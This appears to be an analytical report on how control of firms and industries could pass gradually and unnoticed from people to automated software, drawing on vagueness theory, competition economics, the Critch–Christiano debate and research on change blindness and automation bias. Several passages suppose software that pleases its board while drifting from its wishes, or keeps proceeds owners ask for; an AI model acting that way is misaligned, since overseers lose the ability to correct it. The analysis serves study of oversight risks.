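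*Vagueness, truth and logic* (Fine, 1975) developed *supervaluationism* as an account of vague language. Under this account, a statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, and false if it is false under every one. "People control the firm" could mean that they make at least two thirds, half or a third of the kinds of decision, which would put the last week of human control at 333, 500 or 666. The statement is therefore true in week 200, false in week 800 and neither in week 500.

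"There was a last week of human control" is true under every version, though no particular week is the last under all of them. The supervaluationist can therefore accept ordinary logic without believing in a hidden boundary. Critics find this evasive, because she asserts that there was a last week but, when pressed, says she does not mean there was a sharp threshold.

*Degree theories* let a statement be partly true. "People control the firm" might be completely true (1) until week 333, then lose about 0.003 each week and become completely false (0) in week 667. Under a common rule for "if" statements, the argument's steps are each at least 0.997 true, including "if people control the firm in week 400, they control it in week 401". The small losses add up over many steps, so the conclusion can be false even though each step is almost completely true.

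Degree theorists disagree about whether this makes the argument invalid. Machina, for example, requires a valid argument's conclusion to be at least as true as its least true premise. By that standard the argument is invalid, because its premises are all at least 0.997 true and its conclusion is 0. The main difficulty with the theory is justifying the exact numbers. In this example they start to fall at exactly week 334 and reach zero at exactly week 667, so the theory replaces one sharp boundary with two. It also usually makes "people do and do not control the firm" half true in week 500, which is strange for a contradiction.

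People's judgements, taken together, can change smoothly even if each person draws a sharp line. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates this with the word "tall". If the threshold varies around 180 cm, the chance that someone counts as tall rises smoothly with height. Suppose the firm has 200 managers, and the weeks in which they each conclude that people have lost control are normally distributed around week 500, with a standard deviation of 80 weeks. The share who think so would take about five years to rise from 5% to 95%. Even when the share was rising fastest, only about one manager would change her mind each week, and a colleague could easily miss it.

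Other philosophers have tried to explain why every step looks harmless. Delia Graff Fara suggests that people who directly compare two very similar cases treat them as the same, because telling them apart isn't worth the effort. People at a weekly meeting to approve one more automated decision are comparing two such cases. Diana Raffman proposes that when people change their answer, they also change their minds about some earlier cases. A manager who first decides in week 540 that people no longer run the firm would then say that they didn't run it in week 539 either, although she thought at the time that they did. She would therefore not date the loss of control to week 540, when she changed her mind.

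### Why night is easy to tell from day

A change can be detected even if it has no exact boundary. Dusk has no first moment, but people can easily tell night from day. Belshaw's *On vagueness* quotes Williamson making the same point about heaps, that often we know there is one and often we know there isn't. All three theories allow this. Nobody could name the week when people lost control of the 1,000-decision firm, but a visitor who came in week 100 and again in week 900 would find that people had gone from making 900 kinds of decision to making 100.

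If the firm automated one kind of decision an hour, day and night, it would finish all 1,000 in about six weeks, and everybody would notice. The sorites argument would still apply, because the steps would be the same and just as small. Something other than that argument must therefore explain why the slow version is hard to notice.

The argument also requires that insiders have no clear memory or record of the earlier state. This is more plausible over nineteen years than over six weeks. If 15% of the staff left each year, whatever their length of service, fewer than 5% of the original staff would remain at the end. A manager who compared each year with the one before would also find a difference of about 52 kinds of decision each time and might come to regard that as normal. But the firm would probably have kept contracts, old job descriptions and the minutes of up to 1,000 approvals. Even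 if nobody had read these records, a curious new employee could use them to discover the change in an afternoon.

Even a complete loss of memory might not stop people from noticing that they had lost control. Someone who wakes at midnight and has forgotten the day still knows that it is night, because she can see that it is dark and knows what daylight is like. Similarly, an employee in week 900 could count the decisions people made and conclude that they no longer controlled the firm. She would miss this only if she also lacked a clear view of the present or any idea of what human control looks like. That seems unlikely while people at other firms still make these decisions. It would be more plausible if every firm had automated at the same pace, which is close to Kulveit and colleagues' worry about systems with no outside reference point.

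### Contracts, approvals and other dated events

Every step in the transition has a date. The firm signed a contract for purchasing software on one day and removed a manager's approval from refunds on another, and each date marks the transition for one kind of decision. We can test whether one of these dates also marks the transition for the whole firm by considering what would have changed if the firm had reversed that step alone. If it had restored a manager's approval of refunds in week 650, people would have made 351 kinds of decision instead of 350. If they did not control the firm with 350, it is hard to believe that they would have with 351.

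Some steps could mark a sharp transition. Suppose that in week 430 the firm automates the decision about which other decisions to automate or give back to people. Until then, managers can take back any of the 429 kinds of decision already automated, but afterwards they can do so only with the software's approval. Reversing that one step would restore their power over all the rest, so it has a good claim to be the transition, even though people still make 570 kinds of decision. The sorites argument fails here because weeks 429 and 430 differ more than slightly. The firm would then have had a sharp boundary, and the transition might have gone unnoticed only because it was one routine item among 1,000.

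The argument that control passes without a boundary depends on the order and importance of the steps, as well as their number. A company may take several important steps, such as letting software set budgets that constrain many other decisions. Even if it keeps the right to take those decisions back, it may be unable to do so in practice if nobody remembers how to make them.

People can also date the discovery that they have lost control instead of the loss itself. In one of Christiano's examples, military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored. They learn that day that their authority is only nominal, but they may have lost real control months earlier, while they were ordering things the automated system would have done anyway.

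### Drawing a line on purpose

Law often deals with vagueness by choosing a line. Childhood has no exact end, but many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. But if she admits that she is departing from ordinary usage for a special purpose, she no longer has to defend the exact cut-off. People can judge such a line by whether it is simple and useful and leaves the clear cases unchanged. Williamson (2016) gives an example of why someone might want one. If the council accuses a person of dumping a heap of sand, whether they have to pay a large fine might depend on what counts as a heap.

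The firm could decide in advance to pause automation at 300 kinds of decision, a little under six years in, until its board has reviewed the whole programme. The board would choose 300 because that comes before the disputed weeks, when people clearly still have the power to stop. It would not have to believe that people lose control at 301. A public rule would also help create common knowledge, much as a fire alarm does. Managers who had worried privately would all know that the review was due, and none would have to be the first to look alarmed.

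The board could also keep postponing the review, reasoning that if 300 is acceptable, 301 can hardly be dangerous, and that the review can always wait another week. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington calls a similar pattern the "mañana paradox", in which someone has an unwelcome task to do and it never matters whether she does it today or tomorrow. The count is also easy to manipulate. A firm could merge small and large refunds into a single kind of decision, automate both and count only one. It might also give software control over future automation long before it reached 300, so a sensible rule would list a few such decisions separately and require a review before the firm automated any of them.

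An age of majority avoids most of these problems because a birth certificate records the date of birth and a teenager cannot change the law. The firm's board, by contrast, would be enforcing its own rule against a programme that had probably been profitable for almost six years. A lender or regulator would have less reason to change the rule, but would probably still have to rely on the firm to define what counted as one kind of decision.

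## Why firms take each step, and what might stop them

A board that has promised to pause automation for a review will find the promise easier to keep if its rivals have made the same one. Otherwise, rivals' prices keep falling during the review and the firm loses sales. The lost sales soon appear in its accounts, but the benefit of the pause, that people can still stop the programme, does not.

A commercial feedback loop pushes every firm in an industry to automate. When one firm automates some decisions and becomes cheaper or faster, its rivals match it or lose customers. The savings pay for more automation, and once managers expect automation to continue, they spend less on training people for work that software may soon do. Staff with less training then compare badly with software the next time a manager chooses between them.

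The pressure to match a rival can produce a result that neither firm wants. Two retailers, for example, might each earn $10 million a year with human buyers choosing their stock. The owners of each would give up $1 million a year to have people make those choices. The table shows one retailer's profit. Where the retailer has lost its human buyers, the figure in brackets shows what that profit is worth to its owners.

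| | Rival keeps people | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer keeps people | $10m | $7m |
| Retailer automates | $12m ($11m) | $10.5m ($9.5m) |

Whatever the rival does, the retailer's owners are better off if they automate. The rival's owners reason the same way, so both firms automate, and each set of owners ends up with an outcome worth $9.5 million to them instead of the $10 million they could have had. Profits at both firms have still risen by 5%, so anyone who read only the accounts would think the owners had gained.

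This result depends on how much the owners value keeping human buyers. If they valued it at $3 million a year, each firm would keep its buyers as long as the other did, so a believable promise would be enough. At $1 million, each would break such a promise, and only a binding agreement would work. Firms also have motives other than fear of a rival. When two competing German petrol stations both adopted pricing software, their margins rose, so neither owner had much reason to regret the other's decision.

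Managers' expectations can keep the loop going even when the software is mediocre. If training a buyer costs a retailer $30,000 and earns it $10,000 a year, the training pays off only if her job lasts more than three years, so managers who expect to automate the job in two won't train her. Two years later they have no skilled buyers and purchase the software, so their forecast comes true partly because they acted on it. Jedlička discusses the classic example of such a self-fulfilling prophecy, a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. This report has less evidence for this step than for any other in the loop. Amazon's reassignment of its vendor managers does not show that the company had stopped investing in their skills beforehand.

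### The railway to Ithaca

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described how sensible choices can add up to something nobody chose, and called this the "tyranny of small decisions". His example was a passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was the only reliable way to get there in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or air when they could. The railway could not cover its costs and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of the commuters.

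The travellers had no way to pay for a train they might need later. Suppose 10,000 people each spent $20 a year on tickets and would have paid another $30 to be sure of a train when it snowed. If the line cost $400,000 a year to run, it would lose $200,000 a year and close, even though it was worth $500,000 a year to the travellers. Each of them could still reasonably drive on a sunny day, because one missing fare made no difference to whether the line survived.

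Kahn proposed a test for whether the market had failed. Each person would ask how much they would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the train service. If they would have pledged more than they had spent, the closure was a mistake to that extent. Kahn said this was true of him, but one person's answer is weak evidence about a whole town. Some commuters who were dismayed by the closure might have pledged less than they imagined. But even if he was wrong about Ithaca, his point holds that people who each choose to drive today have not thereby chosen to end the train service.

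The retailer's human buyers are in the same position as the train. Each department head who hands the buying of a product line to software saves money, and none of them pays to keep the retailer able to go back to human buyers in a crisis. Eventually the buyers have so little left to do that the head of purchasing closes the team.

Unlike the travellers, a retailer has senior managers who can consider the combined effect of many small decisions. They could charge every department a fee to keep some buyers in practice, and if they don't, they are partly at fault. No one manages a whole industry, so Kahn's argument applies better to competing firms than to departments within one firm.

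His example also gives no reason to think people would miss what was happening. The railway made one large decision, on a known date, and people complained. The ecologist William Odum found a closer match in 1982, when he applied Kahn's idea to the environment. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared as people converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses. Nobody decided whether to keep the marshes as a whole. Even so, anyone could have seen the loss by comparing the coast with an old map.

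### When it does not matter which firm goes first

Kahn's travellers were dealing with a railway, but firms in an industry mostly respond to one another. This can produce a *robust agent-agnostic process*, which Critch defines in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* as one that tends to reach the same result whichever participants carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is at the front chooses the route, and the people at the front can change along the way.

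In Critch's production web, competition causes faster and cheaper ways of producing things to expand and slower ones to disappear, whichever jobs firms automate first. The retailer's managers control whether it keeps human buyers, because it would have kept them if the managers had wanted to. But they do not control whether the industry automates, because the other firms would have done so anyway.

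Critch points out that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of it. Similarly, a retailer might accept a rule that made every retailer keep some human buyers, though it would never keep them if its competitors didn't. He recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as making individual AI systems safe. He does not think all such processes are bad, and supports, for example, a proposal for regulators to compete to offer good ways of controlling AI risks, so that regulation could keep up with the technology.

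A reviewer who praises Critch's essay objects that almost all of its scenarios assume that a large part of the economy can and does make the most efficient change available. Real firms can stay inefficient for a long time if they are large enough, and their customers may object to the change. The reviewer expects that more work on the scenarios could address this objection. That expectation seems right for industries with thin margins and many competitors, such as household goods. It is less clear for a firm with a monopoly or very loyal customers, where the managers' own preferences might matter more than anything a rival does.

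### An industry can change while its firms stay the same

In Critch's example, the firm that lags behind catches up with the others. A firm that refuses to automate might instead shrink, and control of an industry can then shift even if no firm changes how it makes decisions.

Suppose automated firms produce 10% of an industry's output and traditional firms produce 90%. The automated firms' output is one ninth of the traditional firms', so it has to grow ninefold, relative to theirs, for the two to be equal. If it grows by a fraction *g* a year relative to theirs, this takes

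ln 9 / ln(1 + *g*) years,

which is about 45 years at 5% and about 8 years at 30%.

| Year | Automated firms' share at 5% | Automated firms' share at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 14% | 48% |
| 20 | 23% | 95% |
| 45 | 50% | nearly 100% |

If people control every decision at the traditional firms and a fifth of the decisions at the automated ones, they control 92% of the industry's decisions at the start, weighted by output. That share falls to 60% when the automated firms reach half of the market. Nobody at any firm has approved new software or lost the right to overrule existing software. A manager at a traditional firm could truthfully report that people there still make all the decisions, as they did 45 years ago.

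She might still notice falling sales, which would be the hardest warning to ignore, but that depends on the speed of the change. If the whole industry grows by 2% a year and the automated firms gain at 30%, the traditional firms' sales start to fall in the first year. At 5%, that warning is missing for about 37 years because their sales keep rising. By then they sell about 38% more than at the start, although their market share has dropped from 90% to 60%.

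Warnings could still come from other sources. Trade journalists write about fast-growing competitors, and an employee who moved from a traditional firm to an automated one would see the difference on her first day. Official statistics would help only if they counted automated firms separately, which requires a definition of "automated".

The calculation is also artificial, since few firms would let a rival gain on them for 45 years without copying it. Copying would speed up the shift, but people inside the copying firms would then see their own work change. Some customers may always prefer to deal with people, and the traditional firms' share would then level off above zero.

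### Whether the shareholders would allow it

Christiano, whose own scenario has much in common with Critch's, was not persuaded by the production web. He asked Critch why a company would try to maximise production if its shareholders wanted something else. A company that served its shareholders faithfully could automate just as fully, trade just as quickly and produce just as much. Competition may force it to produce efficiently, but does not determine what happens to the proceeds. If the company's software keeps the proceeds when the shareholders ask for them, its developers have failed to make it do what the owners want. Christiano sees that as the familiar alignment problem, and competition as a reason people might tolerate it.

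Critch replied with a story in which a board appoints an automated chief executive and at first meets it regularly to correct misunderstandings. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them more and more often. The software may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop, but each would be at a disadvantage if it stopped alone. If the software makes 1,000 decisions a day, it can make up to 7,000 under a mistaken priority before a weekly meeting lets the board correct it, and up to 365,000 if they meet once a year.

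Christiano considers software that keeps a board happy at each step, while moving further from what the board really wants, a central example of misalignment. He and Critch disagree partly about what the word means, because Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and blames the boards for accepting less of it. They also disagree on a factual question, whether loyal and capable software would let this happen. Christiano asks why the software would not explain to the board where things were heading. Critch answers that the board has already given up the meetings at which the software could do so. This is not very convincing, since a warning takes only one meeting. His better point is that the board might believe the warning and still be unable to slow down, like the owners in the table who automate and regret it.

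Critch also warns against treating software that is almost perfectly aligned as if it were perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation applies to mistakes that build on one another. If the mistakes stay separate, software that gets 99.99% of its decisions right makes about 100 bad decisions in a million, and its owner would probably be very pleased with it. Regular meetings matter because they can stop one mistake from becoming the starting point for the next.

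The disagreement may depend mainly on how much efficiency firms lose by holding those meetings. Christiano thinks that people could preserve what they value at a very small loss of efficiency. Critch agrees about the long run but expects careless firms to gain an early lead. Under the market-share formula, careful firms that start with half of an industry take about 220 years to fall to a tenth if careless firms gain on them by 1% a year, and about 45 years if careless firms gain by 5% a year. Neither Christiano nor Critch offers a measurement to show which rate is more realistic.

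Another participant in the discussion doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now, since companies try to raise their share price instead. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, by trapping her as a customer, or by ruining a competitor whose shares she also owns. Software that pursued the share price perfectly could do all of these things. Even if Christiano is right about shareholders, people who own no shares have little reason to be reassured by his objection.

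### Property and governments

Property rights and governments might protect people even where individual firms do not. In one version of this objection, people keep explicit control of organisations and have AI representatives to look after their interests. Shareholders do not want to be powerless, so they would ask these representatives for advice, and the representatives would presumably tell them if they were losing control of their companies.

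The researcher Carl Shulman argues that a handful of governments would have the means and the motive to prevent an approaching catastrophe if their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them. On his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year, and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion, so these governments have authority over most of the companies that matter. They already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war with one another.

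Critch was less confident. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would each keep loosening their control over technology until humanity died out. In one version of his story, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, and stricter countries then relax their own rules or fall behind. The same loop would then operate between governments as well as between firms. Shulman granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, though he thought they probably would not.

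Shulman's argument is a good reply to a scenario that ends in extinction, but it applies poorly to the slow loss of control over purchasing, pricing and hiring. Leaders who would act to save their own lives may not act to stop software from choosing most of the kettles the country buys. Even if an honest adviser told them this was happening, they might well see no reason to intervene if prices had fallen.

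Antitrust law can also get in the way, and Critch mentions it as one reason boards fail to agree to slow down. If two retailers agreed to keep their human buyers, a regulator might treat the agreement as collusion to keep costs high. A legislature could exempt such agreements or require firms to keep human buyers, but first it would have to regard the loss of human control as a harm. Property rights are similarly limited, because they give owners the formal authority to stop using the software, but owners can use that authority only if they know what they would prefer and have someone else who can do the work.

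### Whether control pays for itself

Firms may keep control because losing it is expensive. A retailer whose software orders 40,000 kettles instead of 400 has to pay for them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, even when AI is advanced, and that people will spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI. They present this as the median outcome they expect, but give no probability. They also consider the usual idea of "superintelligent" AI incoherent.

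*What will be left for us to work on?*, a later defence of their view, stresses that "normal" does not mean unimportant and compares AI to the industrial revolution in scale. It adds that the framework is useful unless there is some future discontinuity, which could come from recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). In a reply titled *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

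The argument about unnoticed transfer depends less on whether AI is normal than on whether human control keeps its commercial value. Suppose it costs the retailer $4 to have someone check an order, a bad order costs $200, and the check always catches it. Checking saves money while more than 2% of orders are bad. Once the software's error rate falls to 1%, the retailer makes more money by not checking. Commercial incentives therefore protect human control only while the software makes enough errors to justify checking. Amazon did something similar when it made managers justify overriding its software.

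The same calculation is a reason for optimism about large decisions. If a bad decision costs $20,000, a $4 check is worth its cost until the error rate falls below 0.02%. Firms are therefore likely to give up control of individual kettle orders fairly early and keep control of acquisitions and new warehouses for much longer. They could also check a sample of the small orders, as auditors do, and adjust the software's instructions when the sample looks wrong. People working this way would make very few of the decisions themselves but could still control many of them under the counterfactual test.

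Much therefore depends on what the job of "AI control" comes to involve. A survey of job titles might count both an employee who samples orders in this way and one who clicks "approve" all day as AI control. The sum also includes only the retailer's own costs. If its software slowly ruins small suppliers at no cost to the retailer, the retailer has no commercial reason to check for this harm.

### What resistance can do

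All of these objections rely on owners, governments or firms to slow or stop the transfer of control. Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios neglect opposition from workers and the public. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when protesters broke threshing machines. He grants that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived.

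Jedlička's recent examples are milder and perhaps more effective. The Writers Guild of America, a union of screenwriters, contested the use of AI in its 2023 dispute and demanded protective rules. Other people have gone on hunger strike against the development of advanced AI, or have tried to sabotage it by corrupting its training data. Jedlička points out that many workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier groups. He also says that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and none of his examples shows a firm giving decisions back to people.

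Opposition could nevertheless change where the process ends. In the market-share calculation, the automated firms keep the same advantage every year, so they eventually take almost the whole market. If customers, unions and regulators reduced that advantage as the automated firms grew, until it vanished at a 40% share, the firms' share would level off there. A model that includes only reinforcing feedback cannot produce this result, which is why Jedlička's complaint matters. But he also describes feedback in favour of AI, in which people whose jobs depend on AI companies might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" with the money and political power to defend the technology. He does not estimate which side would be stronger, and he accepts that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

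Strikes can also make a hidden change public. Everyone at the firm hears about a strike, so it can create the common knowledge that the worried managers in the 1,000-decision firm lacked. Strikes work best early, while the firm still needs the strikers. If software is ready to do their work, a walkout might only persuade the firm to start using it.

Workers usually organise over something they can see, such as lost jobs or lower pay, and control can pass to software without either. The retailer could wait for its buyers to retire and not replace them, or move them to other jobs, as Amazon did. A union might be satisfied with a promise of no redundancies while software took over every decision its members used to make.

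Differences between countries could provide another warning. Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds, because their laws and institutions differ. If retailers in one country still had human buyers while retailers in another had none, managers in both would have the outside reference point that Kulveit and colleagues fear may be missing. This reference point would last only as long as the slower country could resist the pressure to catch up.

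Finally, Jedlička appeals to *reactance*, the psychological theory that people try to restore a freedom they value when they feel it is threatened. This may explain why some people would fight automation that they experienced as a loss of freedom, but it doesn't establish that they would experience it that way. A manager who thinks she is still in charge, because she can overrule any order on her screen, doesn't feel that she has lost any freedom and so has no reason to try to restore it.

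## Why people inside a firm may not perceive the change

Even a careful manager can wrongly believe she is still in charge. The change may have been too slow for her to notice, or her idea of what being in charge means may have shifted along with her job. She may also trust the software so readily that she mistakes its judgement for her own. Psychologists have tested versions of these explanations in the laboratory, and other researchers have studied how organisations drift into accidents. Hardly any of this research is about who controls a firm, so applying it here depends on analogies, some much better than others.

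### Slow changes in a photograph

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one thing changed over 12 seconds. A chimney might fade from a house, or an object might change colour. The participants knew that something would change and tried to find it. At the end they clicked where they thought the change had happened.

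When the researchers swapped the two versions of each photograph instantly, people found 97% of the objects that appeared or disappeared and 92% of the colour changes. When the same changes took 12 seconds, people found 64% of the object changes and 31% of the colour changes. These figures are probably too high, because people can guess. Participants who saw only one version of each photograph and tried to guess what would change were right 16% of the time for objects and 20% for colours. If everyone who missed a change guessed equally well, people saw about 57% of the slow object changes and 14% of the slow colour changes.

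Other participants looked at the first version for about 11 seconds, a blank grey screen for a quarter of a second, and then the second version. They found 41% of the colour changes, ten percentage points more than the people who had watched the change happen. The difference is only just statistically significant, with twelve people in each group, and there was no such advantage for objects. The colour result is still surprising, because watching a change would seem to be the best way to find it.

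Simons and colleagues offer a speculative explanation. They suggest that people may not bother to memorise what they are looking at because they believe any visible change will attract their attention, whereas those who expect a blank screen know they will have to remember the picture. If this is right, a manager who is sure she would notice software taking over her job has little reason to write down what the job consists of now.

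One participant in a pilot study realised that the changes were not catching her attention, so she began to study each photograph at the start, close her eyes, and open them at the end. A firm could similarly record who decides what and compare that record with who actually decides five years later.

It is hard to say how often people would miss a slow change at work. The participants had an advantage because they knew something was changing and had nothing to do but look for it. But they had only seconds and could not ask to see the first photograph again, while a retailer's managers have years, old records and their colleagues' memories to draw on. The experiment does show that people can miss a large change that is in plain view the whole time, which is one of the claims the argument depends on.

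### The penny jars

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) describes an experiment that looks much more like a manager approving orders. Seventy-six participants saw photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. They could reject each estimate or sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then saw the same inflated estimates for the last six rounds. Those who had seen the slow rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump.

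Some of the approvers may have knowingly accepted inflated estimates. They earned 4% of any estimate they accepted, and faced a 10% chance of a check that would cost them $5 if the estimate was too high. Accepting a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and cost 50 cents on average, so a dishonest approver came out slightly ahead. A second experiment tried to measure what people believed by paying them for accurate estimates of their own after they had seen the inflated ones. Those who had seen the slow rise valued the jar at $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump.

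These findings should count for very little, even though they fit the argument about unnoticed transfer almost exactly. Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. He wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original results. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data for their joint papers. According to the same page, Gino helped collect the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

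Related research on cheating doesn't fill the gap, because it is about what people will accept or excuse rather than what they notice. A student who cheats on a maths test knows that she is cheating. Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment by Welsh and colleagues in which 73 students solved maths problems for money. Some could earn $2.50 for each correct answer from the start, others earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50, and a third group started at 25 cents and earned more in each round. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill*, people were more likely to act unethically when the temptation grew gradually, though encouraging them to be vigilant reduced the effect. But Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, reports on four experiments whose results conflict with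 the idea that people become corrupt gradually.

### When the meaning of a word shifts

People might see every decision clearly and still misjudge the trend, because their idea of what they are counting has changed. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked them whether each dot was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range, but for some students this share later fell to 6%. As blue dots became rare, those students began to call dots blue that they had previously called not blue.

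The effect persisted when the researchers told students in advance that blue dots would become less common, when they told them to be consistent, and when they offered $10 to the five most consistent students, though the prize seems to have made it smaller. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. In a version closer to office work, participants judged 240 proposals for scientific studies, and they rejected more of the borderline ones as clearly unethical proposals became rare.

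The idea of a human decision could widen in a similar way. Suppose the retailer's managers choose half of its orders from scratch and adjust the software's draft for another 20%. They count the adjusted drafts as the software's work, so they would say that people decide 50% of the orders. Some years later they choose only 6% from scratch and still adjust 20%. If they now count adjusted drafts as human decisions, they would say that people decide 26%. They would see a fall of 24 percentage points, when by their original standard it was 44. If they came to count any order that a person had approved, they would see no fall.

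Levari and colleagues did not test a concept like this one. The students' idea of blue also widened just as much when blue dots became rare suddenly as when they did so gradually. So although this mechanism might explain why people underestimate how much control has passed to software, it gives no reason to think they would judge this more accurately if control passed quickly.

The mechanism could also make managers more alert. If they are looking for bad orders, and bad orders become rare, they may start to object to doubtful orders they would once have let through. This seems to depend on whether they find out about their mistakes. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Without feedback, people again called more of the ambiguous dots blue once blue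 dots had become rare. When told after each dot whether they were right, they called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

Lyu and colleagues explain this by the mistakes people hear about. When blue dots are rare, most of these mistakes are false alarms, so people become reluctant to say "blue". The same reluctance can be dangerous in a search for threats. In an earlier experiment with simulated airport X-rays, people missed far more guns and knives when these became rare.

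A firm could easily give its managers feedback about the wrong things. Amazon's managers had to justify overriding the software, so they would presumably have heard about their needless corrections more often than about the bad orders they let through. That would make them slower to object. Nobody would tell them whether they were right to think that people still made most of the decisions, so their idea of a human decision could widen. This is a guess about how two laboratory effects might combine. A firm could fairly easily prevent the problem by writing down at the start what counts as a human decision, for instance an order whose quantity a person chose before seeing the software's suggestion.

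The effect may not be general. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point out that it appears in judgements of women's body size but not of men's, which suggests that social expectations influence it. They also trained a small neural network on categories whose frequencies changed, to test whether simple learning from a sequence would produce the effect. The network showed the opposite effect, assigning too many ambiguous cases to the common category. Managers' idea of control may therefore not widen, even though students' idea of blue did.

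Evidence from outside the laboratory covers a more relevant length of time. Moore and colleagues (2019) studied Twitter posts about the weather and found that people stop remarking on unusual temperatures after a few years of them, as if using a *rolling baseline*, a standard of comparison that moves with the recent past. However, extreme temperatures still made people's posts gloomier after they had stopped mentioning them. Employees who no longer complain about their software may likewise still mind what they lost, and a director who relied only on complaints would not find out.

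### How organisations come to accept a departure from their own rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart in flight, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber seals should have kept closed. The seals were not supposed to be damaged in flight, but when engineers found damage after earlier flights, they analysed it and concluded that there was still enough margin to fly safely. Each safe return made the next case of damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", and she argued that the people involved were mostly following the organisation's procedures.

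A retailer might, for example, have a rule that a buyer must read every order above $50,000. One December the buyers are too busy, so they approve a few dozen large orders unread, and nothing goes wrong. The next year they do it in November as well. After a few years the rule is still in the handbook, but a new buyer who follows it is considered slow.

But Challenger is a poor example of people failing to notice a problem. The engineers found the damage, measured it and wrote it up. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against flying in such cold weather, and managers overruled them. If a firm lost control of its decisions in this way, its files would probably contain a reasoned justification for every step, but nobody would have had the job of asking where the steps were leading.

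Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety, proposed a more general model in 1997. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Crossing one bankrupts the firm, crossing another gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third leads to accidents. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier methods to avoid exhaustion. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the accident boundary. If there are several layers of protection, a shortcut that removes one has no visible effect, so nobody learns how close that boundary is.

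This model fits the approval of software's recommendations fairly well, because a buyer who stops reading orders saves the retailer money and herself work. The drift can continue even if everyone involved sees it happening. The model fits less well once the drift has gone too far. In a factory, that eventually causes an accident, and an inquiry can then trace how it happened, but a retailer might have a good quarter after people have lost control of its purchasing, and nothing would prompt an inquiry.

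### Reviewers who come to defer

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to rely too much on what an automated system tells them, even when they have good reason to doubt it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes drivers who followed their satellite navigation into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. In an experiment at the carmaker Volvo, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. An excessive purchase order is much harder to recognise than an object on the road, so people checking a firm's orders may miss a larger share of errors.

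In February 2026, two academics at the Wharton business school introduced the term *cognitive surrender* for a more complete kind of deference, in which a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". A buyer who approves an order without reading it knows that she hasn't read it, and could tell her boss that control had shifted. But if she reads the software's reasons and adopts them as her own, she would honestly report that she had considered the order and agreed with it, without realising that control had shifted.

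AI agents may make both kinds of deference more common. The Polish science news site Kopalnia Wiedzy describes a 2026 article on the subject by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. An agent carries out many steps and then asks a person to approve the result. She has to reconstruct a process she took no part in, which can be harder than doing some of the work herself. When requests arrive faster than she can read them, she starts to take fluent writing as a sign that the work is correct and the presence of sources as a sign that it is reliable. She also gives later requests less attention, because by then she trusts the agent and wants to finish.

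Suppose a buyer has three hours to review 90 orders and needs ten minutes to check each one properly, by reading the forecast and comparing the suppliers' quotes. She can check 18, and must approve the other 72 unread, reject them unread or leave them until the next day, when 90 more will arrive. If her boss judges her by how quickly she clears the queue, she will probably approve them.

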